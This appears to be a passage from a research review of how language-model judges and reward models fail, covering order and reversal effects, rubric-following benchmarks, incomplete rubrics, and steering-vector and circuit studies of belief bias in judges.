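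However, these percentages somewhat overstate the role of order, because the audit counted a failure as an order effect even if the judge had also failed to follow the criterion. Order doesn't explain all of Qwen's difficulty. In the 184 families where its choices never changed with the order, its fidelity was still 21.7 points below its base accuracy, compared with 31.5 points in the other families. Llama's choices were unaffected by order in only one family, so the same check isn't possible for it.

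A prior and an order effect can also work together. If a rubric favours one biography and the judge's prior favours the other about equally, a slight preference for the first position can decide the choice. Qwen's choices changed with the order most often under the reversed rubric (38.8%, against 29.3% under the base version), which is consistent with this explanation. But the evidence is weak, because the rate for one of the paraphrases was also high, at 32.7%.

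Earlier work also found that order affects verdicts. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent, then reversed the question. For seven of the ten, swapping the order of the summaries caused more inconsistent verdicts than reversing the question did. Llama 3 8B was an exception, giving consistent answers only 48.9% of the time when the question was reversed but 76.1% of the time when the summaries were swapped.

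The order of the candidates can also make a bad judge look perfect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe an earlier version of their test that they withdrew because the correct candidate always came first. A judge that always chose the first candidate would have had a perfect score. The same version contained a prompt that accidentally swapped the meanings of the answers, which made every judge look more inconsistent than it was.

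Uyar's experiment used only small, old judges, and order may affect a stronger judge less. But irrelevant features still influence current judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias, including position bias, on judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. A reversal test on a current judge therefore still needs to show each pair in both orders.

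### Reversed scoring scales

Kim and colleagues reversed only the scoring scale, so that 1 was the best score, and converted the results back for comparison with ordinary scores. Any remaining difference could come from the reversal or from the judge's normal variation, so they also ran the ordinary version twice. They then calculated

$$\text{deficit} = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

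where the first term is how often two ordinary runs give exactly the same score, and the second is how often an ordinary run and a converted reversed run do.

For example, GPT-5.4 rated news summaries from a dataset called SummEval. Its two ordinary runs agreed on 86.2% of scores, and its ordinary and reversed runs agreed on 81.9%, a deficit of about 4 points. Gemma 4 31B's ordinary and reversed runs agreed on 80.8%, so without the repeated ordinary run the two judges would have looked about equally reliable. But Gemma's two ordinary runs agreed on 97.7% of scores, so its deficit was 16.9 points.

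| Judge (SummEval) | Ordinary runs agree | Ordinary and reversed runs agree | Deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Across seven judges and five datasets, 34 of the 35 deficits were above zero. GPT-5.4's deficits ranged from 0 on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, to 15.5 on MT-Bench, whose ten-point scale offers more ways to disagree. The deficits were calculated from unrounded figures.

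Noise can produce a small deficit and make a judge seem unaffected by the reversal, because a judge that already disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret this kind of subtraction when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 fell below that level on all five datasets. On JudgeBench, where its deficit was 0, its two ordinary runs agreed only 73.3% of the time. Gemma's large deficits are better supported, because it agreed with itself at least 91% of the time on every dataset.

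These measures count only exact matches, so a change from 4 to 5 has the same effect as a change from 1 to 5. Most changes were probably small. Kim and colleagues used Gemma's scores to rank the systems that had written the summaries. The rankings from its ordinary scores and its converted reversed scores had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 means identical and −1 means completely opposite. If Gemma had ignored the reversal and kept giving high numbers to good summaries, the converted ranking would have been upside down. Gemma evidently applied the reversed scale in the right direction, but the numbers still affected its exact scores.

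As a remedy, Kim and colleagues averaged each ordinary score with the converted score from the reversed run. Compared with a single ordinary run, averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases and improved accuracy in 17 of 21 cases on datasets with a known better answer.

Averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so the fair comparison for averaging an ordinary run with a reversed one is averaging two runs in the same direction. The comparison covered four judges on five datasets. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two ordinary runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. For instance, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with mixed directions than with two ordinary runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs. Averaging across directions therefore removes the need to choose one, but there is little evidence that it cancels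 the bias.

### Asking for the worse answer

Reversing the question can even help. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) asked judges which of two answers was *worse* and took the other as the winner, a method they call goal-reversed prompting. They tested it on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, showed every pair in both orders, and gave a judge credit for a pair only if it was right both times.

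| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |

The gains were largest in maths and reasoning. Song and colleagues suggest that finding one definite mistake may be easier than explaining why an answer is better, or that asking for the worse answer may counteract a tendency to approve, but they did not establish which explanation is right. Judges also tended to be more consistent across the two answer orders when asked for the worse answer, which accounts for part of the gain under such strict scoring.

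This result shows that the word "worse" alone is not an obstacle, at least for judges of this strength. The judge can keep its usual standard, that the correct answer is better, and name the other answer. Its prior helps it do this. The reversed scale is similar, because the judge can still regard a summary as excellent while giving it a score of 1.

Reversals seem to be harder when the standard itself changes. On BioRubric, the judge has to shift weight from one fact to another, whereas on a reversed medical criterion it has to pass a response for a feature it would normally count as a fault, and often interpret a negation as well.

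Goal-reversed prompting doesn't test whether a judge will reward the worse answer, because the label for "Assistant A is worse" was "B>A", so the judge still marked the better answer as the winner. A direct test would use the same pairs but tell the judge to award a prize to the worse answer. If the judge identified the worse answer but didn't give it the prize, lack of skill couldn't explain the failure.

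## What judges do when the criterion is unfamiliar or incomplete

A judge can misapply a new criterion even when it conflicts with none of the judge's beliefs. For example, a teacher might ask for answers whose examples get steadily harder. This is one reason it is hard to attribute failures with reversed rubrics, like those Bagaria and colleagues found, to the judge's prior beliefs.

### How a reward model learns a single standard

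The pairs of responses that train a reward model often record which one people preferred but not why. In the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a detailed answer scores 2 and a brief one scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the detailed answer 73% of the time. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that a customer service chatbot may need brief answers while a research assistant needs detailed ones. Both needs are ordinary, but a fixed score ranks the detailed answer first in both cases.

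A user can add the new principle to the prompt, but nothing in the training data taught the model that a stated principle should change the ranking. The model may not even have learned the standard people had in mind. For example, if they chose accurate answers that also tended to be longer, it may have learned to reward length rather than accuracy.

Yu and colleagues therefore propose a score *S*(*P*, *Q*, *X*) that depends on the principle *P* as well as the prompt *Q* and the response *X*.

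### RABench and RewardAnything

To test this ability, they wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They kept 50 for a benchmark called RABench and combined them with prompts about general conversation, maths, code and safety. Ten language models then wrote responses, each trying to follow the given principle.

Four other judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which enough of the judges, such as three of the four, supported every pairwise preference. Two people then checked each ranking, and only those both accepted stayed in the benchmark. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

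| Model | Type | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Conventional reward model | 63.0% |
| GRM 3B | Conventional reward model | 64.8% |
| FsfairX | Conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | General model | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | General model | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | General model | 82.5% |
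| RewardAnything 8B | Trained to follow principles | 81.9% |

The conventional reward models score above the 50% expected from random guessing, but they may not be following the principles at all. When Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of their own model without any principles, it still put 67.4% of pairs in the right order. Presumably some of the ten writers were better than others, and a good writer tends to do well under most principles. Most of the pairs would then be congruent, and a score of 65% or 70% would be weak evidence that a model had used the principle.

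RewardAnything is Qwen3 8B trained by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples with the other 150 principles. For each example, it wrote out its reasoning, then scored and ranked the responses. 85% of its reward depended on agreement with a consensus of model judges, with larger penalties for confusing a very good response with a poor one. The other 15% depended on whether its output was complete and readable.

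This training raised the model's accuracy from 71.3% to 81.9% on principles it had never seen. Using the same data to teach it to imitate the correct outputs directly lowered its accuracy to 62.3%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. Without its written reasoning, the trained model's accuracy was only 73.9%.

RABench's main weakness is that its correct answers began as rankings by model judges. Suppose all four judges gave too much credit to accurate answers when the principle concerned only tone. The human checkers could only accept or reject a ranking, so if they noticed the mistake, the benchmark would have lost an item that exposed a shared prior. If they missed it, the mistaken ranking would have become the correct answer. The checkers agreed with each other 89% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.57, where 1 is perfect).

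RewardAnything was also trained on a consensus produced in the same way, without human checks, so its high score may partly reflect agreement with those judges' tendencies. Three of the four judges were also tested, though Gemini's modest score suggests that being a judge did not guarantee a high score.

### PrincipleBench

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a smaller test, PrincipleBench, built from human labels alone. It has 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one response met a principle and the other didn't. The seven principles are that a response should be clear, accurate and relevant, avoid repetition, use the right language, include essential information and meet all the user's requirements.

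Their own reward model is given a principle and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to whether a response meets it. It chose correctly in 91.6% of pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data, which can't be given a principle, chose correctly in 89.5%, only about ten pairs fewer.

The small difference reflects the test more than the models. A response that repeats itself or leaves out essential information is usually worse overall, so a model can pick the right response without knowing the principle. PrincipleBench has more trustworthy labels than RABench, but its principles are more conventional. A better test would have human labels and many incongruent pairs.

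RewardAnything scored only 73.5% on PrincipleBench, partly because a judge comparing responses had to pick the better one in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% in both orders.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning version of their own model, which rates one response at a time and so avoids this problem. It scored 83.8%, lower than the version that answers immediately. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to focus on correctness and neglect other qualities. But the reasoning version also did worse than the Bradley-Terry model on the accuracy principle itself (84.0% against 91.5%), so a focus on correctness can't be the whole explanation.

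### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) comes closer to counterintuitive objectives. It contains 1,012 requests, half in Chinese and half in English, that conflict with habits models pick up in training. It mainly tests models on writing answers rather than judging them. The table compares the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3 235B on the English requests.

| Type of instruction | What the model has to do | Ordinary | Reasoning |
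|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Code without comments | Write working code with no explanation | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 21.7 | 57.9 |
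| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Instructional induction | Solve a problem that only looks like a familiar one | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow instructions that change partway through | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 51.9 | 68.5 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the non-reasoning version on five of the eight types, with the largest gains where the request was explicit and odd. It did much worse at question correction, but that task requires the model to object to the question rather than follow a strange instruction. The two versions were trained differently, which could explain some of the gap, but Doubao-Seed-1.6, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, also did best with it on.

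Success at following ordinary instructions predicted these results poorly. The ordinary version of Qwen3 235B ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, but fifteenth on the inverse test. OpenAI's o3 had the best English score, 75.7. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

These scores don't directly show how well the same models would judge. A model that makes five typos when asked for six may have understood the request but failed to carry it out, whereas a judge only has to count the typos.

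But the researchers did need a judge to mark the answers. They compared its verdicts with scores that human experts had given to two responses per question, and the first judge was right 88% of the time. They then picked the most accurate model and a suitable prompt layout for each type of instruction, and added detailed explanations of the scoring with a few examples. Accuracy then rose to 98%.

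This is one of the more encouraging results about judges and strange objectives, in contrast to the experiment on false reference answers, where worked examples barely helped GPT-4o. But the researchers made all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. They also chose the models and layouts for their accuracy on labelled examples, and *Inverse IFEval* describes no further check on new examples. Anyone repeating the method would need experts to label examples of each new type of instruction. For an objective with no labelled examples, 88% is probably the more relevant figure.

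### When a rubric doesn't determine the winner

A rubric can be clear about each criterion and still leave out how to combine them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "How can I get to campus?" as an example. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric lists four criteria but no weights, so the last two columns show two possible weightings.

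| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Let *x* be 1 for a criterion that only A meets, −1 for one that only B meets and 0 if they are equal, and let *w* be its weight. A's lead is then

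$$\text{lead} = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

With the first weighting, A's lead is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, so A wins. With the second it is −0.40, so B wins, and with equal weights they tie. The rubric justifies a winner only if the lead has the same sign under every weighting the rubric allows.

A judge could reply that the rubric doesn't determine a winner, or it could name one and state what it assumed. Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a judge names a winner without stating the assumption.

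The first experiment tested whether judges could decline to name a winner when told to. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger, and five pass-or-fail criteria. The judges received the exact result for each criterion, so they couldn't misread the answers. They were told to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and were explicitly told not to weight the criteria or take a majority vote.

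Six judges without reasoning made no mistakes when the criteria didn't conflict. On 1,345 pairs where the criteria did conflict, the judges wrongly named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two responses, judges picked the same response in both orders in 577 cases. That response always met more of the criteria, so these choices matched the majority vote that the prompt had forbidden. Many other choices depended on order. GLM-4 9B, which had the highest error rate, picked the response in the same position both times on 766 of the pairs.

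Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1 Sol, which read the actual answers, never broke it in 400 attempts.

But reasoning can't supply a rule that the user has left out. When the prompt for the same 400 attempts gave no rule for conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 176 of them. It recorded a conflict in its notes every time, yet in 119 cases it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The required output format also changed between the two conditions, which may account for some of the difference.

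It's debatable whether this is a fault. Someone who asks which answer is better usually wants a choice, and a sensible default may be what they would have picked. But they can't see the default or correct it, and two judges with different defaults could rank the same answers differently while both appear to follow the rubric.

A complete rule doesn't remove the judge's influence on the verdict either. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers for which four people agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness did not all favour the same answer. Under an explicit rule against naming a winner when these qualities conflict, GPT-6.1 Sol still named one in 16 of 45 valid attempts. It had applied the rule correctly to its own ratings of the three qualities, which showed no conflict. An overall preference may have affected each rating, or its ratings may have reflected something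 that the people missed.

Some judges may make the opposite mistake and ignore whatever the rubric omits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this "criteria loophole bias" in *Curse of Knowledge*. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) goes further and claims that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. This is true of a judge that strictly follows the rubric, but some essay judges marked down harmful conclusions under a rubric that didn't mention harm.

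### Judges that use their own version of a criterion

Even a complete rubric may have less influence than the judge's own idea of quality. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) found early signs of this when GPT-3.5 rated news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of a different quality more closely than human ratings of the same quality. Its scores for the four qualities also resembled each other more than the human ratings did.

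Hu and colleagues then designed 18 ways to damage one quality of a text without changing the others. For example, they changed a summary of a conversation about tablets so that it recommended the wrong brand. A judge should lower the summary's score for factual accuracy but not for fluency. They report that even GPT-4 confused different qualities.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied how judges combine criteria when nobody specifies the weights. They distinguish between explicit bias, which comes from the instructions, and implicit bias, which the judge brings to the task. Their judges rated chatbots' answers for correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and gave an overall preference. Chatbots' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

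Those correlations don't show that style determined the result, because the same judge gave all the scores and a good chatbot may do well on several criteria at once. Better evidence came from altering one chatbot's answers. The chatbot's overall score fell by 96% when its answers were made sarcastic, by 63% when they were made as short as possible, and by only 13% when an important factual error was added to each. The comparison is uneven, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one fact. Still, most users would presumably care more about whether an answer is correct than whether it is polite.

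Tests from 2026 found similar preferences. *Judging the Judges* compared plain text with the same content in markdown, with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that writing style also affects how judges rate research ideas.

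Whether more detailed instructions help depends on the criterion. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues gave judges a general request to rate quality, then the name of a criterion, then a full rubric. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the general request, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the rubric. The rubric may have added so little because the model didn't use it, or because the model already applied the criterion as people did.

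The full rubric helped more with unusual criteria. On a set of stories rated for qualities such as surprise and empathy, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.26 when they were given only the criterion's name to 0.32 when they were given the rubric. This suggests that judges use a rubric when their own idea of the criterion is inadequate, though agreement remained low.

A judge also has to interpret a rubric's wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric OpenAI wrote to detect political bias. The rubric includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions disagree about what these terms mean, so a judge has to choose one interpretation.

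Researchers don't define even simpler terms, such as fluency, consistently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) compares three studies that asked models to rate the fluency of summaries from the same dataset. One gave the model the definition that the human raters had received, one gave it a new definition, and one gave it none. Some of the apparent disagreement between model judges and people may therefore come from giving them different instructions.

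People also differ among themselves. Pan and colleagues applied a fixed rule to ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer overall. The prediction was wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three other people. A judge that interprets "helpful" as most people do could therefore disagree quite often with the person who wrote the rubric.

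## Evidence from inside models and from attempts to reduce the effect

To find out why a model gives a wrong verdict, researchers can measure its internal activity before it answers, then alter that activity to see whether the answer changes.

### Probes and steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an *activation*. In the last layer, the activation at the end of the prompt determines which word the model is likely to write next.

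A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, such as whether an argument is valid. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that if a probe is accurate, the information must be easily accessible at that point in the model. The model may still not use that information.

A probe can also detect something other than the intended property. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that warned against it, with 97.8% accuracy. The paired prompts had the same structure but different wording, so the probes may have detected the advice rather than any bias it caused.

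A *steering vector* tests whether a direction in the activations affects the answer. Researchers average the activations for two groups of inputs and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

While the model processes a new input, they add this vector to its activation *h* at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the added vector, and a negative α reverses its direction. If adding a vector derived from valid and invalid arguments makes the model call more arguments valid, then that direction influences the verdict.

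Researchers compare two directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi used these methods in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* to study ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether 1,280 syllogisms were valid and, separately, whether 1,056 statements were true. The content effect is the same quantity as the effect of belief in the 1983 experiments. It was 35 points for Qwen2.5 32B when the model answered immediately, compared with 47 points for people in the 1983 experiments.

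To find the validity direction, the researchers took the average activation just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, to learn what the model treated as valid. They found the plausibility direction in the same way from "true" and "false" answers. In late layers, steering along either direction could reverse nearly every verdict on the matching task.

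In the two models the study examines most closely, the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. As a control, the researchers compared validity with two unrelated distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower terms, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

"Valid" and "true" both express approval, so the overlap might partly reflect a general tendency to approve. The low similarity with "harmless", also a favourable word, is evidence against a general tendency. But neither control involved judging whether something was correct, so the overlap could still partly reflect a narrower tendency to say "correct".

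Because of this overlap, the plausibility vector could reverse models' verdicts on validity, and the validity vector could reverse their judgments of truth. In nine of the ten models, more than 75% of verdicts could be changed this way at one or more layers.

Models with more similar directions also tended to show larger content effects. Across 57 model-prompt combinations, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a content effect 5.6 points larger (95% confidence interval 1 to 10). This estimate is suggestive but imprecise because it comes from only ten models.

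Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because chain of thought reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. In Qwen2.5 32B, it cut the effect from 35 points to 10 and moved the activations for "valid" and "invalid" further apart. Plausibility may have shifted the activations as much as before but changed fewer verdicts because of the wider separation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to separate the concepts of validity and truth inside the models. They subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the models' activations while they judged validity. This cut Qwen2.5 32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at about 82%. They picked the layer to modify after comparing the results for all layers, so the improvement might be smaller on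 new data.

They suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. They did not test this.

### Steering models towards correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, computed a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation before wrong verdicts from its average before correct ones. They used 2,400 syllogisms to compute the vector and tested eight small models on 2,400 others. They steered about three quarters of the way through the layers, where probes had shown that information about validity and plausibility was clearest.

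Steering at its best strength raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut its content effect from 44 to 6. But response bias also raises this measure of content effect, as it does SemEval's, and Llama's results before steering were not far from those of a model that gives every argument the same verdict. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting response bias.

The effect of changing α supports this reading. A negative α generally made models more accurate on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones, as if changing α moved the threshold for saying "valid". For two of the eight models, no fixed value of α improved the results.

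Valentino and colleagues then let the direction of the push depend on the argument. For each new syllogism, their method finds the training examples with the most similar activations. It then pushes the model in the direction that suits valid or invalid arguments, depending on whether most of those examples are valid. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 78% to 93% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.

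The result suggests that Llama's activations contained better information about validity than its verdicts reflected. However, the method depends on 2,400 examples with known correct verdicts, which it in effect uses to estimate the answer before the model gives it. Someone with a new rubric would rarely have that many labeled examples.

Steering also transferred unevenly to other reasoning tasks. Applying the fixed vectors from the syllogisms raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, from 54% to 56%, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62% to 52%.

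Worked examples in the prompt were a poor substitute for steering. Four random examples increased the content effect in six of the eight models.

### Tracing a syllogism through a small model

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry out a logical inference. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and B is a plausible wrong answer.

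They focused on attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Some early heads push the model towards B, because "All A are B" has just appeared in the text. Others detect that B appears in both premises, and a further head then suppresses it. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

To test this *circuit*, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with an average value, which removes the information those heads carry about the particular argument. The model performed worse when they replaced the heads in the circuit, but as well as before when they replaced all the others instead.

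With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was largely sufficient when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", but not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". For arguments with false premises, the model also depended on attention heads outside the circuit, which Kim and colleagues think carry knowledge about the world.

Changing the subject of the argument should make no difference to whether B or C is right. When the arguments used letters, the change left the model's average preference for the right answer the same. When they used words, that preference fell by 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, a drop about three times the size of the original preference, though the effect varied widely between arguments.

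GPT-2 was at least 60% accurate on four of the 15 valid forms, and the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four. Some other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, suppressed the repeated term in a similar way. This is good evidence that world knowledge can affect a small model's answer even when the model has a working logical mechanism. But completing a sentence is simpler than judging an argument, and larger models may work differently.

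### Steering a judge

Those three studies all used reasoning tasks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, applied similar methods to judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.6 points. Notes that most reviewers had found the answer *helpful* also lowered them, by about half a point.

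In Llama and two other open models, each kind of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that direction while a judge scored an ordinary answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a biased case returned the score almost to normal. A random vector of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had about half the effect of the matching one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

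Xu and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the activations to identify which cases would lose at least one point because of a cue, then tested it on three unfamiliar datasets. Given one case that would lose points and one that wouldn't, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so 63% of the time.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was better. Three of the four steering vectors they tested corrected 97% of the cases where Llama had wrongly chosen its own summary. A reminder in the prompt corrected none, and further training corrected 49%.

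But those three vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the cases where Llama had rightly chosen its own summary, so they didn't make it a much better judge. Further training corrected fewer mistakes but reversed only 11% of these correct choices.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the measured self-preference in judges comes from uncertainty about which answer is better, so some of the mistakes attributed to self-preference may have a different cause.

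Neither steering study tested an objective that conflicts with what the judge believes. A direct test could use the replaced reference answers from Lee and colleagues. Researchers would find one direction for "matches the reference" and another for "is true", then check whether judges whose two directions are more similar make more mistakes when the reference is false.

### Instructions to look for counterevidence

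Psychologists have also developed ways to make people question their own ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on language models, using a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, but so would 1, 2, 3, because the rule is just that the numbers increase.

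The language models received similar puzzles with many different rules and had 45 turns to guess and test. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this more often tended to solve fewer puzzles.

One intervention was an instruction to pick a property of the model's last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was an instruction to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. For six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two interventions. For five models without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the instruction to try opposites but fell to 13% with the two-rule version.

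Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to imitate tests produced under the instruction to try opposites, but left that instruction out of the prompt. The trained models solved more puzzles with new rules and did better on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. The researchers also gave models problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, telling them when an answer was wrong and allowing up to five more attempts. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were too small to be statistically significant.

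The failure in this puzzle is confirmation bias in choosing evidence, whereas belief bias affects how someone evaluates an argument or output they are given. A judge that reads one essay and one criterion has no experiments to choose, so the remedy is more relevant to judges with tools, which decide which tests to run or which files to open. Such a judge could look for cases where the code fails instead of confirming that it usually works, though Jhaveri and colleagues did not test this.

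### Trained reasoning and prompted chain of thought

Judges that reason before they answer are usually more accurate on ordinary tasks. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models choose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised each model's average accuracy by about 10 points. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 79% to 90%. Its verdicts also stayed the same about 91% of the time, up from 85%, when the researchers added irrelevant cues or changed the order of the answers.

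Reasoning was also more efficient than adding worked examples. It less than doubled the computation for the 4-billion-parameter model, while seven worked examples increased it about eightfold and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points.

Safety questions were an exception, since reasoning can't supply a safety policy that the prompt leaves out. On these questions, the same model was 84% accurate without help, 88% with reasoning, and 95% with a detailed rubric instead of reasoning.

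The evidence on written explanations in general is more mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were usually less consistent when they answered without an explanation, though a few of the best models did slightly better without one on hard questions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that chain of thought usually helped with pairwise choices but made scoring of single answers worse in 30 of 40 comparisons. When the reference answer was absurd, chain of thought usually made GPT-4o's grading worse, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did far better than the ordinary version.

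One possible reason is that a model may use chain of thought to defend an answer it already favours. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated the beliefs of three small models from the probability each model gave to each answer before reasoning. Mistral 7B, the model they examined most closely, usually kept its answer when it was confident beforehand, right or wrong. Its reasoning in those cases was also shorter and gave fewer arguments against the alternatives.

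This fits GPT-4o's grading, since chain of thought did the most harm with the absurd references, which GPT-4o could presumably reject most confidently. It doesn't explain why chain of thought reduced the effect of belief on syllogisms.

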